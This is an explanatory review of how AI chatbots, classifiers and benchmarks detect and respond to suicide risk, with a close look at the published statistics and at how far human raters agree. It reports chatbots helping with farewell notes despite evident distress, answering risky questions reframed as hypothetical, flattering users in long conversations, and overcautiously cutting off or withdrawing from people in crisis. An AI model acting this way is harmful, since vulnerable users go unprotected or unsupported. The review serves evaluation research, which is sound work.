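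Test messages in which crises are easy to spot can also inflate results. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes a newer filter for mental health conversations, developed by the health technology company Verily. Its developers wrote 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises, including suicide, abuse, psychosis and eating disorders. The risk is explicit in 91% of the crisis messages. Misspellings, abbreviations and some slang make the messages more realistic, but two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on which were crises, which suggests that few were ambiguous. A model that fails on this set is clearly unsafe, but a model could pass and still miss indirect messages like those that got past Cerebral's filter.

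These systems are all meant to find messages that need attention now. Levi-Belz and colleagues mention a model that Bhandarkar and colleagues instead trained on patients' online portal messages to predict suicide-related events over the next 30 days. Its accuracy was similar to that of widely used assessment tools.

### How much faster people get a response

At Cerebral, the main benefit was speed. Before the system went live, patients waited more than nine hours on average for a response to a chat message. In October 2022, the daily median time from a patient sending a flagged message to a specialist reviewing it was 8 to 13 minutes. Most of that delay came from the software's ten-minute cycle, and the specialists typically took a minute or less.

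Swaminathan and colleagues describe this as an improvement of nearly two orders of magnitude, but the before and after figures measure different things. The nine hours is an average for all chat messages, while the later figure is a median for flagged ones. Long waits can raise an average without affecting the median. If six in ten messages were answered in under ten minutes and the other four waited 23 hours, the average would be over nine hours but the median would be under ten minutes. The later figure also counts only the time until the specialist presses the button, which may be some time before the patient hears from anyone. It leaves out the crises that the system missed, which reached the specialists through the usual channels.

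There was no comparison group either, so changes in staffing or procedures around the same time could have contributed. Even so, the system very likely helped, because every ten minutes it brought urgent messages to people whose job was to look for them. Otherwise, those messages would have sat in an inbox with questions about appointments. The size of the gain is uncertain, but any clinic that starts from a shared inbox is likely to see a large one.

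At Crisis Text Line, the model cut the median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3. Long waits fell by more. Before the change, a quarter of high-risk texters waited over 35 minutes, and afterwards a quarter waited over 11 minutes. These figures do not include the texters the model moved down the queue.

Faster triage should help, because the most dangerous period of a suicidal crisis can be short. Swaminathan and colleagues did not measure whether faster triage reduced suicide attempts or hospital stays, and they left its effect on hospital and emergency department visits to later research.

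## How well AI chatbots recognise danger in their own conversations

Most people who write to a helpline are in some distress, but people also use general-purpose chatbots for recipes, homework and computer code, and only a tiny share of their messages concern suicide. About one chat in six at Sahar contained suicidal ideation, and about one message in 180 at Cerebral indicated a crisis of some kind. OpenAI estimates that about one ChatGPT message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

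The danger can also build up over many messages. Suppose the woman who means to hold on until her sister's wedding tells a chatbot so. The day after the wedding, she opens a new conversation and asks for help with a letter thanking her sister for everything. The request looks harmless without the first conversation, so software that checks each message or each conversation separately will miss the danger. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reports that the big AI companies all have filters for single messages, but that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that it is hard to keep a chatbot safe over a long conversation.

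A chatbot service has to detect danger and reply to it. Often one model writes the replies while a separate classifier monitors the conversation and can trigger a banner or a human review. Most tests score only the replies, which are only partial evidence of detection. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reason that these tests provide some evidence about detection because a chatbot can't respond appropriately to a risk it hasn't recognised. But a model that ended every reply with a helpline number would offer help to every suicidal user without recognising any of them, and a model can detect the danger and still answer badly. Zuromski and colleagues, who work at Crisis Text Line, found almost no research on how well consumer chatbots detect suicide risk in real time.

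### OpenAI's estimates and its 91% score

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The message estimate is broader because it includes hints and less serious thoughts. Neither estimate shows how many users are at imminent risk.

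OpenAI warns that both estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on the estimated rate of something so rare. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless message in 2,000 will produce a rate of 0.05% even if no user is suicidal. If the true rate is 0.05% and the same classifier finds every real case, it will produce a rate of about 0.1%, twice the true one. A classifier that misses indirect messages can make the estimate too low. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations, but it gives neither the sensitivity nor the PPV of its classifiers, so outsiders can't tell whether 0.15% is too high or too low.

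In the same announcement, OpenAI reports testing an updated version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Software graded whether each reply complied with the company's rules. The updated model complied in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to draw bad replies, and it says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The 91% also doesn't measure sensitivity, the share of suicidal users whom ChatGPT recognises, because the score counts a reply as a failure whether the model overlooked the danger or noticed it and handled it badly.

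The scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) are even weaker evidence about detection. The graders checked only whether replies contained anything OpenAI's policies forbid, so a model that responded to a suicidal message by changing the subject might pass. The pass rate rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for self-harm intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for self-harm instructions.

OpenAI also estimates that replies breaking its rules on suicide and self-harm became 65% less common in real use. It can count such replies only in conversations it finds, so if its detection software and ChatGPT miss the same indirect messages, both the earlier and later counts omit those failures. Clinicians working with OpenAI judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. This is better evidence that the replies improved,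 although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4o and that version of GPT-5.

### Remembering earlier conversations, and alerting a contact

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two changes made in May 2026 and meant for cases like the letter to the sister. The company trained ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of what the user wrote earlier in the conversation. It also introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes in which a separate model records earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can consult these notes in later conversations, but only for a limited time and only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

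In OpenAI's tests, safe replies increased by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. When the danger became clear only across several conversations, they increased by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave 70% of replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

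The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is good but leaves room for some serious errors, such as a summary saying that a user has a plan when the user was describing a character in a story. Users liked everyday replies written with and without the summaries about equally, which suggests that the summaries don't make ChatGPT noticeably over-cautious. However, a summary can only help if the software detected something worrying in the first conversation, and OpenAI doesn't report how often the software fails to write one when it should.

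The other change that month was Trusted Contact, the opt-in feature that can alert someone close to the user after trained reviewers have checked a flag. The person named has a week to accept the role. When ChatGPT warns the user that it may send an alert, it also suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with their contact. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. At Cerebral, specialists reviewed flagged messages in a daily median of 8 to 13 minutes.

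Human review should prevent many false notifications, but it can't help people the software doesn't flag. Suppose 100 enrolled users are in serious danger, the software flags 70 of them, and the reviewers approve 60 notifications. Forty contacts won't be notified, 30 of them because no reviewer saw the conversation. OpenAI concedes that a notification may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing. It has published no figures on how many people in danger the software misses, how many flags the reviewers reject, how many notifications are mistaken or how long reviews take in practice.

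The feature also works only for people who sign up for it. Sophie Rottenberg, who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her family and therapist, might never have named a contact. Warning users before alerting the contact is fair, and may prompt some to call that person themselves. But it also gives users who want secrecy a chance to take back what they wrote, much as experienced texters learn which answers lead to an ambulance being sent.

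### What Anthropic, Google and others disclose

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also uses a classifier. It scans conversations on Claude.ai and can trigger a banner that directs the user to a helpline. Under Anthropic's protocol, its detection systems should pick up users who may be suicidal, people who want advice on helping someone else, and people working with fiction about suicide. Showing the banner to a novelist is therefore what Anthropic intended, but in a study of suicidal ideation it would be a false positive. This broad definition suits a banner, which a novelist can ignore, but would be a poor basis for alerting relatives. Anthropic's published accounts don't include the classifier's sensitivity or PPV.

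In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk. The model refused 0.075% of harmless requests on topics such as suicide prevention research. Including harmless requests makes this test more informative than most, because a model can't do well on both measures by treating every mention of suicide as an emergency. In scenarios with several turns, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1.

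Anthropic also had its models take over real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Users had shared these conversations through a feedback button. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of them and Opus 4.1 in 36%. This measures recovery from a bad start, which matters in long conversations, but the danger was already apparent when the model took over. Anthropic ran all these tests without the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives on Claude.ai, so users there may get somewhat different replies.

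Later models have not improved on every measure. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports some regressions in responses to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. The company says that updating Claude.ai's system prompt largely dealt with these and some child safety problems. That may not help people who use the same model through another company's app, which has its own instructions. The card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reports mixed results on safety tests in general, with the model responding badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic has since replaced that version too.

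Other companies had disclosed less by February 2026, judging by the policies that Saltz and Leibowicz collected. When Google's Gemini flagged a prompt as very likely to be about suicide or self-harm, it directed the user to crisis resources and did not continue the conversation. Meta offered developers a safety model with a category for suicide and self-harm, and let them decide whether to block a reply or show a banner. xAI's Grok shared crisis resources, though reportedly not consistently, and DeepSeek had no public policy on the subject. More companies had published policies than had clearly explained how they detect danger, respond to it and measure their success. Zuromski and colleagues conclude that nobody outside the companies knows how accurately deployed chatbots identify suicidal young people.

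### Labelling posts from Reddit

Researchers without access to a company's classifier can still ask its language models to label texts. *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 Reddit posts labelled by mental health professionals. The labels covered passive and active suicidal ideation, self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse, and recorded whether each was past or ongoing. Claude Sonnet 4 gave exactly the right set of labels for 82.2% of the posts and GPT-5 for 81.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 78.2% of 586 posts, as a content filter blocked the other 14. Newer models have since replaced all three.

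These scores don't measure how well the models detect suicidal ideation, because a model that correctly labels a post as suicidal but wrongly adds a child abuse label is marked wrong for the whole post. The models' overall recall, 87% to 88%, doesn't measure it either, since it covers every kind of crisis and counts "no crisis" as a label to find.

The published examples suggest that the models have more trouble judging the severity of suicidal thoughts than detecting them. One person hoped to die in their sleep, and another was unsure whether they would act on their thoughts. The clinicians labelled both as passive ideation, but GPT-5 labelled both as active. A service that used GPT-5's labels to order a queue would place both people too high, which is a safer mistake than placing them too low.

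The definitions may have caused part of the confusion. Byun and colleagues' passive category covers levels 1 to 3 of the C-SSRS, although level 2 means thoughts of killing oneself and level 3 means thoughts about how to do it. The woman waiting for her sister's wedding, who thinks about killing herself most evenings, would still count as passive. Their active category also includes posts that mention a method, which can be a sign of level 3 on the C-SSRS. A model that uses "active" in its ordinary clinical sense would lose marks for some reasonable answers.

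Another expert re-examined 131 posts on which the clinicians' labels differed from the answers of both GPT and Claude. This probably corrected some errors but, as with the re-reading of SafeUT conversations, it could only raise those two models' scores.

A Reddit post is also easier to judge than a chatbot conversation in some ways. It is a complete account written for strangers who need the background, while a chatbot gets the story in pieces, between requests for help with other things. Crises were common in this set, with 69% of the posts describing one. For PsyCrisisBench, Deng and colleagues labelled transcripts from a Chinese psychological hotline for mood, suicidal ideation, planning and risk. Those transcripts are closer in form to a chatbot conversation, but the callers had chosen to contact a crisis service.

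### Recognising distress and acting on it

The largest recent test of chatbot replies against a clinician-written standard is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 simulated conversations. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others. An AI model usually drafted each conversation's checklist of about ten items, and a clinician then revised it heavily. The team tested 25 models, and three AI judges decided by majority whether the final reply met each item.

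| What the reply should do | Median model | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Offer steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Give suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Say it is no substitute for a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |

The first row is the closest figure here to a detection rate, but the judges could only infer from the reply whether the model had recognised the danger. For example, if an item requires the reply to identify a possible suicide attempt, and the reply gives an emergency number without naming the danger, one reader could pass it and another could fail it. The clinicians who checked the judging agreed on only about 75% of these items. All 718 simulated users are in some kind of distress, so the test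 can't measure how often a model detects danger where there is none.

Rein and colleagues' main finding is that the reply missed at least one item about crisis resources in 35.3% of the conversations where it met every item about recognition. A reply could fail by naming 988 but leaving out a specific safety step that the clinician wanted, so this figure is not the share of suicidal users who got no referral. The team examined 200 of the failures and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help during the conversation, and 82% did so in the final reply. If that sample is typical, about 2% of all the conversations with full recognition offered no route at all (5.5% of 35.3%), and about 6% offered none in the final reply.

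Still, two in every hundred is a lot of people for a popular chatbot, and a generic referral may not be enough for someone who has already made an attempt. The scores were nearly the same whether the user was planning an attempt (70.0%) or already acting (71.9%). A model that recognised how serious the danger was should score higher in the more urgent cases, though the items for those cases may have been harder to meet.

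Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest overall, meeting 88.4% of the checklist items by weight, compared with 71.4% for the median model. It also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words against 320 for a typical model, which gave it more chances to meet checklist items. When scores were adjusted for length, it fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a good safety plan takes some space, but a person in acute distress may not read such a long reply.

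Llama 4 Maverick, an older model, scored lowest at 41.2% and met only 20% of the recognition items. It was also one of the three judges, but its low score is weak evidence that it judged badly, because checking a reply against a written item is much easier than noticing danger unprompted. A second panel of three different judges ranked the models almost identically.

The same gap between noticing and checking appeared when Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models their own failed replies. Each model compared its reply with one that met the missed item. For 85% of the lost marks, the model could identify the better reply after reading the item, but did not prefer that reply when it hadn't seen the item. More training on recognising distress would not fix this, because the models could mostly identify what the clinicians wanted but did not rate it as an improvement. Some argued that leaving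 it out was right.

### Indirect requests and long conversations

A chatbot may be most likely to miss a user's distress when the user asks for help with something else. Transluce, a nonprofit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of AI models and users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymous patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most helped too readily with farewell notes and suicide-themed fiction when the user's distress should have been apparent.

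Many replies in Transluce's simulations urged the user to seek support but also supplied the requested text. Such replies would pass any test that only checks for a helpline number. Similarly, ChatGPT advised Rottenberg to see a professional and later helped with her suicide note.

Other tests have found the same weakness with indirect signs. Fifty clinicians designed 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long, for mpathic, a company that tests AI models. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, scored highest. In a study that Zuromski and colleagues review, researchers wrote messages that mention a loss and then ask a factual question whose answer could help the person plan a suicide attempt. Neither part is alarming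 by itself, so a model needs to connect them. Chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time.

Users can also hide the danger on purpose. Zuromski and colleagues describe a test in which the user first said plainly that they were at high risk, then presented the next question as hypothetical or academic. Despite this disclosure, most of the models gave enough information to answer the original question in fewer than two further turns.

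Even 15 turns is short compared with the months that some people spend talking to a chatbot. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to provoke failures in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The testers recorded at least one violation in 18 of them, most often flattering agreement with the user. These results show that a model can pass short tests and still fail later in a longer conversation. They can't show how often this happens to ordinary users, because the testers were trying to provoke failures and used only one small model.

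### When chatbots overreact

A chatbot can also be too cautious. It may refuse to discuss suicide with a student, or stop talking to a suicidal person immediately after giving them a number to call. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a person in crisis may harm them. The person may also not call the number. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, none of whom reported using a crisis line that the chatbot had suggested. Some found the suggestion distressing.

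Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested whether a chatbot subtly withdraws from clients who reveal suicide risk. Forty-three therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open research model. Each client had seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness, a past attempt or an earlier stay in a psychiatric hospital, and revealed one per message. They put each message into their own words, then marked whether the reply acknowledged the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, named a specific resource and invited the client to keep talking.

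The model nearly always showed empathy, but only 14% of its 829 replies invited the client to continue. Invitations also became rarer as the conversation went on. When the client disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% by the seventh message. Over the same conversations, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk. It seems to have recognised the danger better as the evidence grew, so a test that scored only recognition would have shown an improvement and missed the decline in invitations.

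It isn't clear that the disclosures caused the withdrawal. Every new message added a risk factor, so the effect of greater risk can't be separated from the effect of a longer conversation. Testing neutral conversations, such as chats about gardening, would have shown whether the model also issues fewer invitations by the seventh message when there is no risk. OLMo-2-32b is also much weaker than current commercial chatbots, which may behave differently. The low starting rate is harder to explain away, and issuing so few invitations is a poor response to someone who has just disclosed a past suicide attempt or a history of self-injury.

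Safety filters can cause a more obvious kind of withdrawal. One of the 25 services that Rein and colleagues tested returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues scored each empty reply as zero, whereas a test that rewards refusals would have counted it as safe.

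## How far human judges agree, and what that does to measured accuracy

Researchers measure the accuracy of most models that classify helpline chats, patients' messages or Reddit posts by comparing their ratings with those of people who read the same text. If two trained readers often disagree, a model can't always match both, and its score depends partly on whose labels the researchers used.

### Agreement beyond chance

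The simplest measure of agreement is the share of messages to which two readers give the same label. It can look impressive when crises are rare. Suppose two readers each check the same 100 messages:

| | Second reader: crisis | Second reader: no crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: crisis | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First reader: no crisis | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 92 messages. But two people who each picked 10 messages at random would agree on about 82, because they would both pick about one and both pass over about 81. Cohen's kappa measures how far the readers got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

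kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here, the kappa of 0.56 is a better guide than the 92% raw agreement, because the second reader agreed on only six of the ten messages that the first reader called crises. If each reader had called half the messages crises and they had still agreed on 92%, kappa would be 0.84.

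Researchers also use several measures related to kappa, which can give very different values for the same labels. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and, like kappa, is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, and is 0.90 for the table above. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) cites a German test of a nurses' suicide risk scale in which the median item had a kappa of 0.64 and an AC1 of 0.85.

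Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three raters graded 20 posts on a four-level scale, and each pair had a weighted kappa of 0.94 or more. Each pair disagreed on two or three of the posts, always by one level, and the weighting counts a one-level disagreement as a ninth as bad as a three-level one. If the four levels were equally common, unweighted kappa would be roughly 0.80 to 0.87. Twenty posts is a very small sample, and the other 496 labels in the dataset come from one rater.

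### How well readers agree about risk

Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018), in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, gave what they believed was the first evidence that clinicians can rate suicide risk consistently from social media. Four experts read posts by 245 people on SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts or worried about someone else. They rated each person's risk as none, low, moderate or severe (a high risk of an attempt in the near future). Agreement between pairs of experts averaged 0.81 (alpha). The two experts given detailed instructions agreed slightly more (0.84) than the two who relied on their training (0.77), but the difference may be due to the individuals, since there was only one pair of each kind.

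Agreement among paid crowd workers who followed the detailed instructions reached an alpha of only 0.55. Their errors were mostly overestimates of risk. Their combined ratings put 96 people at severe risk, including 34 of the 44 whom the experts rated at that level.

Even the experts' consensus depended on whose ratings Shing and colleagues combined. They used a statistical model that estimates how reliable each rater is. With the ratings from either pair of experts, the model put 78 people at severe risk, and 61 of these were the same people both times. With all four experts' ratings, it put only 44 people at severe risk. So at least 17 people were classed as severe using each pair's ratings but not using all four experts' ratings.

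Agreement varies widely across later Reddit datasets. In *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025), annotators who sorted 2,499 posts into four levels had a kappa of 0.56. In *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025), psychologists and trained assessors who scored posts from 0 to 6 reached 0.82. Four psychiatrists rated 500 users for the dataset in *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* (2021), with agreement of 0.79 between pairs and 0.69 across the group. Volunteers and psychologists who judged only whether chats on the Israeli helpline Sahar contained suicidal ideation had a kappa of 0.73. The levels, posts and statistics all differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the raters. Even so, trained people may often disagree about a label that is treated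 as "ground truth".

*Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment* (Torino, Delvecchio and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with written case descriptions in which both psychotherapists and psychology students agreed poorly, and worst about moderate risk. Torino and colleagues plan to test whether five minutes of training and the C-SSRS improve agreement. Their comparison will be hard to interpret because the trained group will choose from three risk levels while the others choose a number from 1 to 9.

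Raters agree more often on whether to intervene than on the exact level of risk. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* measures both, grouping moderate with high risk and low with none for the decision to intervene. If four raters choose "moderate" and a fifth chooses "high", exact agreement is 80% but all five would intervene. Shing and colleagues' two pairs of experts agreed exactly on 69% of the 245 people, and on 84% when their verdicts are grouped the same way. Some of that gain is chance, since two groups are easier to match than four. Kappa, which corrects for chance, rises only from about 0.57 to 0.64.

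Doctors who meet the patient don't agree perfectly either. In *Emergency medicine and psychiatry agreement on diagnosis and disposition*, 408 pairs of trainee doctors, one in emergency medicine and one in psychiatry, each assessed the same patient independently. They agreed about suicidality 82% of the time. For 57% of patients, at least one of the two doctors judged the patient suicidal, so if the two specialties made that judgment about equally often, kappa was about 0.64. That is no better than many of the figures for text. But the doctors spoke to the patient separately, and a patient may tell two doctors different things. People who read the same transcript have identical evidence, which makes agreement easier even if the transcript leaves out something important.

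Measuring how much text leaves out would require clinicians to judge the same people from typed messages and from an interview, which none of these studies did. *Accuracy of telepsychiatric assessment of new routine outpatient referrals* (2007) shows how such a study could work, although it compared video with face-to-face interviews. Agreement between the two methods was about as high as agreement between psychiatrists, so video seems to have added little disagreement. A study of text would also need to measure agreement between clinicians, because some of the difference between text and interview ratings would occur between any two clinicians.

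### K-Bench and agreement with a consensus

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that tests how chatbots handle conversations about suicide, self-harm, substance misuse and domestic violence. An AI model plays the person seeking help, and an AI judge does the scoring. To check the judge, six clinicians rated 151 transcripts, with at least three clinicians for each. They graded the severity of each danger as none, low, high or imminent.

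| Severity of | Two clinicians agree | AI judge agrees with consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk | 65.7% | 77.5% |
| Self-harm | 83.9% | 86.8% |
| Substance misuse | 70.9% | 83.4% |
| Domestic violence | 80.6% | 82.1% |
| All four | 75.3% | 82.5% |

Raters disagreed most about suicide risk. If raters use the four levels in the same proportions, they will agree by chance at least 25% of the time, so 65.7% agreement corresponds to a kappa of at most about 0.54. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, particularly high and imminent. Readers could easily disagree in this way about the woman who means to hold on until her sister's wedding.

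The K-Bench judge's headline figure is higher, at 94.2%, but it leaves out these severity ratings. It covers 6,751 comparisons about how the chatbot behaved, such as whether it explored the danger and respected the person's autonomy. Some of those items were easy to agree on. The judge matched the consensus on every clinical judgement item, but chatbots on the public leaderboard average 99.8 out of 100 in that category, so the answers can't have varied much.

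It is tempting to conclude from the table that the AI judge is more reliable than a clinician. The two columns are not like for like, because a consensus is steadier than any of the people who contribute to it. Suppose each clinician answers a yes-or-no question correctly 85.6% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two clinicians will agree 75.3% of the time, since they can both be right or both be wrong. The majority of three will be right 94.4% of the time. A fourth clinician, no better than the others, will then agree with that majority about 82% of the time:

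0.856 × 0.944 + 0.144 × 0.056 ≈ 0.82

The K-Bench judge scored 82.5%, and the whole gap between that and 75.3% is about what one more ordinary clinician would have produced. This is only a rough guide, because real severity ratings have four levels and the clinicians' mistakes are surely not independent. For suicide risk alone, the same calculation gives 71%, below the judge's 77.5%.

But the judge had some advantages there. Vowels and colleagues tuned its instructions on some of the 151 transcripts included in the published figures. Two members of the research team also settled ties and discrepancies among the clinicians using the scoring guide, which was in the judge's instructions. A fairer test would compare the judge with a clinician whose ratings had not gone into the consensus.

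### VERA-MH, where clinicians rated the chatbot

VERA-MH, a benchmark from the American mental health company Spring Health, includes a more equal comparison. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user. They mainly rated whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and kept within the limits of an AI, rather than how much danger the user was in.

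Agreement among the clinicians had an alpha of 0.77. GPT-4o, used as an AI judge, had an alpha of 0.81 with their consensus. When Bentley and colleagues counted it as one more rater, alpha for the whole group was 0.76. GPT-4o therefore agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a good result for an automated judge.

Clinicians faulted the chatbot for missing risk in only 4 of their 270 ratings on risk detection, but in 144 of 270 ratings they faulted it for not establishing whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was safe. In 63 of their 229 disagreements, one clinician saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm.

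Other studies of chatbot replies, including OpenAI's, have found much less agreement. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed. Correlations can be low partly because the replies are all of similar quality, but the psychiatrists also had different standards. One wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to a machine, so they gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 for stating the limits of AI. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

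Averaging scores works well for random errors, which tend to cancel out, but it doesn't settle differences of principle. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 4 and another gives it 2, neither would defend the average of 3. VERA-MH's raters probably agreed better because their form broke each judgement into specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about safety. A detailed form makes ratings more consistent, but it also means the benchmark adopts one answer to such disputes.

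### When the labels are wrong

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are truly at risk. Trained raters read what all 1,000 have written, catch 85 of the 100 and wrongly label 45 of the others as at risk. The researchers then test a perfect model, which flags exactly the right 100 people, against the raters' labels:

| | Raters: at risk | Raters: not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model flags | 85 | 15 | 100 |
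| Perfect model does not flag | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The perfect model appears to have a sensitivity of 65% (85 of 130) and a PPV of 85% (85 of 100). The 15 people the raters overlooked count as the model's false alarms, and the raters' 45 false alarms count as its misses.

Two models could each be exactly as accurate as the raters, with one making mistakes independently of the raters and the other repeating the raters' mistakes about the same people.

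| | True sensitivity | True PPV | Measured sensitivity | Measured PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 100% | 100% | 65% | 85% |
| As good as the raters, independent errors | 85% | 65% | 57% | 57% |
| As good as the raters, same errors | 85% | 65% | 100% | 100% |

The model that copies the raters' errors gets a perfect score and the model that makes no errors scores lower, so a developer choosing by these scores would pick the worse model.

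If the crowd workers' verdicts were the reference labels for Shing and colleagues' data, a model that exactly reproduced the experts' consensus would find only 34 of the 96 people the crowd labelled severe, a sensitivity of 35%, while a model that copied the crowd would score 100%.

Models and raters are likely to share errors because they use the same text, and often because the model was trained on the raters' labels. If someone falsely but convincingly denies suicidal thoughts, a rater and a model may both rate the risk too low, and the study will count the model's answer as correct. The operator and GPT-4 both underrated the risk for the 13-year-old girl who called the Beijing hotline. Adding more raters won't fix this kind of error, because they can all believe the same false denial.

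VERA-MH gives a rare opportunity to check clinicians' ratings against something other than more ratings, because each simulated user had a scripted level of suicide risk. When asked in a separate question to rate the users' risk, the clinicians matched the script in 149 of 208 ratings, and 53 of the 59 mismatches were too low. The simulated users may not have expressed the risk in their scripts, in which case the clinicians read the conversations correctly. But a model that gave the same ratings as the clinicians would also have rated risk below the script about a quarter of the time, and a test against the clinicians' ratings would have shown no errors.

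Agreement with human readers therefore shows that a model reads as people do, but both could still be wrong about the person. Careful readers are a good standard for suicidal ideation, but the disputes in K-Bench suggest they are a weaker one for imminent risk. Their agreement is very little evidence of whether someone will later attempt suicide. Vowels and colleagues say that K-Bench does not predict attempts, and Shing and colleagues acknowledge that they could not validate their experts' ratings without health records or outcomes.

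### Why a consensus may still be the right target for triage

Shing and colleagues reasonably respond to this problem by pointing out that clinicians diagnose many conditions, including schizophrenia, by judgement, without a test to confirm the diagnosis. They think a good model of how clinicians assess risk could be very valuable even if it didn't predict outcomes.

The argument is strongest for triage. A helpline with 200 unread messages needs to know which ones a trained counsellor would answer first if there were time to read them all. A model that reproduces that choice is useful even if nobody knows which writers would have attempted suicide. When people hide suicidal thoughts, the model does no worse than a counsellor would with the same messages, and the counsellor who replies can still ask about those thoughts. The argument does not extend to the decisions about treatment and discharge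 that concern NICE.

A majority vote may also be the wrong way to set reference labels for ordering a queue. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues had four trained raters check 100 young people's histories on the German service krisenchat for 16 risk factors, and counted a two-two split as "absent". If two of the four saw a suicide plan, it would be labelled absent, and a model that flagged it would be marked as raising a false alarm. A plan adds three points to the risk score, and losing them is enough to move anyone from the high band to the moderate one. A service deciding whom to answer first would probably want to see every message that worried two of four trained readers, and perhaps every message that worried one.

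## How rare events limit prediction and triage

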